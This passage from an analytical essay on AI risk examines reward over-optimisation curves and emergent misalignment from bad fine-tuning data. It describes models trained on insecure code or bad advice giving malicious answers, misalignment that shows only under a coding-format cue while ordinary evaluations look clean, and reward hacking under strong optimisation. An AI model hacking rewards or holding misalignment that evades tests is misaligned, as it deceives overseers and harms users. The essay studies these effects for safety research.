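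The result also depends on whether distance is measured by d or by KL divergence, which is d². With a = 1.2 and the same α and β, the shortfall is 2.4 if d is certain to be 3, and an even chance of 1 or 5 raises the average to 3.2. In KL divergence, the certain value is 9, and an even chance of 1 or 17 lowers the average shortfall to 2.3. For reinforcement learning, d is the more practical measure because, without a penalty on divergence, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. This makes d roughly proportional to the number of steps, which the developer controls.

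*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that rescaling the proxy or shifting its zero changes the shortfall, so the shortfall shouldn't be used to compare unrelated tests. These changes affect the shortfall's size more than its shape. A proxy score that is linear in d stays linear after either change, so all the curvature still comes from the gold score.

### Fresh feedback and more of it

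Developers can reduce over-optimisation by collecting new judgements and retraining the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement-learning formula to k rounds of retraining, assuming that α and β stay the same in each round, and found that the predicted gold score rises by βd log k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds and found that over-optimisation shrinks but never disappears, with the gains beginning to level off after three rounds. Because the predicted improvement is proportional to d, it reduces the shortfall without changing its curvature. On this formula, a given uncertainty about d adds as much to the expected shortfall after ten rounds as after one.

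Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far the amount of feedback limits the gain. They modelled the problem as choosing the best of many random options from noisy comparisons. In their model, the true reward can't exceed the starting model's by more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In terms of d, the limit rises in a straight line until the feedback runs out and is flat afterwards. If the proxy's score carries on rising, the shortfall must eventually grow with every further step, which is a convex curve with a kink.

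The test of the formula used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that each proxy could reach rose with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. When the comparisons had no noise, this fit explained 97 to 99% of the variation. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxies almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but the growth is slow either way. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of log M by only 40%. A developer who optimises harder each year therefore needs far more feedback to avoid the steep part of the curve.

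### How much bad training data it takes

In a second group of experiments, researchers make models misaligned on purpose. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. If bad behaviour rises with the share of bad data in training, plotting one against the other may show whether small amounts of bad data do little harm.

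Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different mixtures of good and bad answers, and tested it with 44 questions. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad health advice, but for insecure code it took 75%, which looks like a threshold that differs by subject. However, a feature inside the model that they linked to toxic characters rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad. The misalignment score was still zero at that point, so the model had begun to change well before the test could detect it.

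Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a much larger gap between what a model does on ordinary questions and what it can do. They trained models on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations, then asked each model eight open-ended questions, both as written and with an instruction to format the answer as a string of Python code, which resembles the insecure training data.

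| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, ordinary questions | GPT-4o, with the coding cue | GPT-4.1, ordinary questions | GPT-4.1, with the coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The figures are the shares of misaligned answers. On ordinary questions, the share is almost flat up to 90% insecure code and becomes large only when all the data is insecure code, which fits a threshold or a strongly convex curve. With the coding cue, most of the rise happens before 20%, so the curve is concave.

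Under the cue, GPT-4o gives 22.3% misaligned answers when the share of insecure code in its training data is certain to be 20%. A gamble with the same average share, a 2 in 9 chance of 90% and otherwise none, gives only 5.6% on average, if a model trained on no insecure code gives no misaligned answers. The effect of uncertainty about the training data depends on which questions we ask afterwards. Individual questions also differ from the average curve. On some, misalignment appeared abruptly beyond a certain share, and on others it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell.

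*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of bad data instead of its share. After an open model, OLMo 3 7B, was trained on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Training on 1% of the examples (about 60) had little effect, while training on 5% (about 300) produced about the same rate as the full set. Misalignment therefore jumped somewhere between those two amounts and then levelled off.

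Part of this jump may come from the training schedule. Paulo and colleagues usually train in batches of 16, so 60 examples give the model only about four updates, while the learning rate warms up over ten. When they repeated the examples to keep the number of updates constant, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment and the least influential 1% barely raised it. The choice of examples mattered as much as the number. One selection of 5% gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another gave only 20%.

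The shape of the curve depends on which quantity is varied. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) ranks training sets by how openly harmful they look. Insecure code, the least explicit, had almost no effect on the Qwen2.5 model. Bad medical advice produced 21.7% misaligned answers, risky financial advice 13.9%, and advice on extreme sports, the most explicit, only 6.4%. Because medical advice produced the highest rate, varying the explicitness around that level would lower the average. There is also some evidence that misalignment changes sharply over the course of training. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a 2025 study by Turner and colleagues found that models learn misalignment within a narrow window of training steps.

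Many of these experiments have thresholds, but they don't share a common one. A threshold on one test can be absent on another, and Wang and colleagues' internal measure suggests that some thresholds mark the point where a test starts to detect a change that began earlier.

### Bad scores and real harm

None of these experiments measures harm in the world. In the reward experiments, the vertical axis is the score another model gives an answer. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up also leaves out the gap between the judgements people give and what they actually want. The horizontal axis measures distance from a starting model, not misalignment. A system could move far from that model without acquiring harmful goals, or become dangerous after a small, targeted change.

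The rate of misaligned answers is more relevant, but it counts praise for dictators and a tip on fraud as one bad answer each, and nobody acts on either. A rate of a few percent may also reflect the disturbance caused by any further training. *Position* (2026), which argues that misalignment research needs stronger evidence, reports that models trained on harmless data gave misaligned answers in 5.9% of cases in one test and 4.5% in another, about the same as the 4.0% that others had reported for models trained on insecure code.

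The effect is also easy to reverse, at least on ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code to near zero using about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a sharp fall in misalignment after 40 data points and suggests that the effect may be brittle and superficial. The reversal can also be superficial. Dubiński and colleagues still found misaligned answers to prompts with a coding cue after training on 10,000 harmless examples.

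The rate of bad answers could be a kind of harm, in which case the curves above are damage functions for bad training data. If it is instead a measure of misalignment, the curves only show how misalignment changes with bad training data, and the curve from misalignment to harm is still unmeasured. An assistant that answers questions badly 20% of the time may do twice the harm of one that does so 10% of the time, but a system that controls a power grid might do nearly all its damage the first time it acts badly.

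### When capability and misalignment rise together

Uncertainty about capability and uncertainty about misalignment can also combine. Let C be capability and M misalignment, and suppose that harm is their product. Expected harm is then

E[CM] = E[C]E[M] + Cov(C, M).

The covariance, Cov(C, M), is positive if C and M tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. It equals the correlation times the two standard deviations. If C and M are independent, the covariance is zero, and more uncertainty about either one doesn't change expected harm as long as the averages stay the same. If they are positively correlated, more uncertainty about both raises expected harm.

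Suppose C is equally likely to be 2 or 8 and M is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The table compares this with the case where C is known to be 5 and M to be 2. It also includes two other rules for harm, one convex in misalignment and one concave.

| Harm equals | Both certain | Independent | High together | One high when the other is low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C × M | 10 | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| C × M² | 20 | 25 | 37 | 13 |
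| C × √M | 7.1 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 5.7 |

Whether capability (C) and misalignment (M) tend to be high together matters more here than the shape of the curve. Even the concave rule gives more expected harm under uncertainty when they do, and even the convex rule gives less when one tends to be high while the other is low. Neither quantity has a natural unit, and changing the units can change the size of their covariance. Its sign depends less on the units. If higher capability never lowers the chance that misalignment exceeds a given level, whatever that level is, the covariance can't be negative in any units.

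The best argument that they do rise together is that the same training produces both. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review, says that a high proxy score goes with real quality early in training, but that strong optimisation pushes a model towards unusual answers, where the proxy no longer tracks quality. Past the peak in the curves of Gao and colleagues, further optimisation raises both the proxy score and the shortfall in real quality. Their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they caution that their formulas may fail once models can. Marklund and colleagues' result that a capable agent needs a far more detailed objective to stay safe also supports the argument.

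*The limits of corrigibility* makes a related but different argument, that the more powerful and long-term an AI system's decisions are, the more it matters that the system has human values right. That is a reason to multiply capability by misalignment when estimating harm, because the same error does more damage in a stronger system, but it doesn't show that stronger systems make larger errors.

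The direct evidence is thin and mixed. GPT-4.1 gave more misaligned answers than GPT-4o under the coding cue at both shares in the table, but Dubiński and colleagues weren't studying capability, and two models can't establish a trend. Gao and colleagues did compare sizes, and found that a model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. The gold scores peaked at almost the same distance, and the shortfalls were nearly equal. But they too compared only two sizes, both tiny by current standards. Larger *reward* models had a smaller β, so a more capable overseer reduced the problem.

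Training a model to behave badly can also damage its abilities. When Wang and colleagues rewarded models for wrong answers, misalignment rose as training went on, but the later versions were more often incoherent, so the worst-behaved models were probably not the most useful to an attacker. Christiano's argument gives another reason to expect misalignment to fall as capability rises, because a more capable corrigible system should be better at working out what its overseers want.

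The covariance in the formula, however, is across the futures that a forecaster considers possible, and comparisons between existing models are weak evidence about it. If companies race each other, capability may grow quickly while they spend less time on alignment, which would make the covariance positive. But if AI systems do much of the research, they might speed up work on alignment as well as capability. I can't find a measurement that would settle which is more likely. Someone who thinks AI progress will be either very fast and careless or slow and careful has good reason to assign a positive covariance.

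Developers can change the relation by withholding systems that are high on both. In the "high together" case with harm equal to C × M, withholding the worse system cuts expected harm from 13 to 1 if tests always catch it, and to 7 if they catch it half the time. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on mixed data did almost perfectly on the ordinary questions, so a developer who relied only on those questions would have released them.
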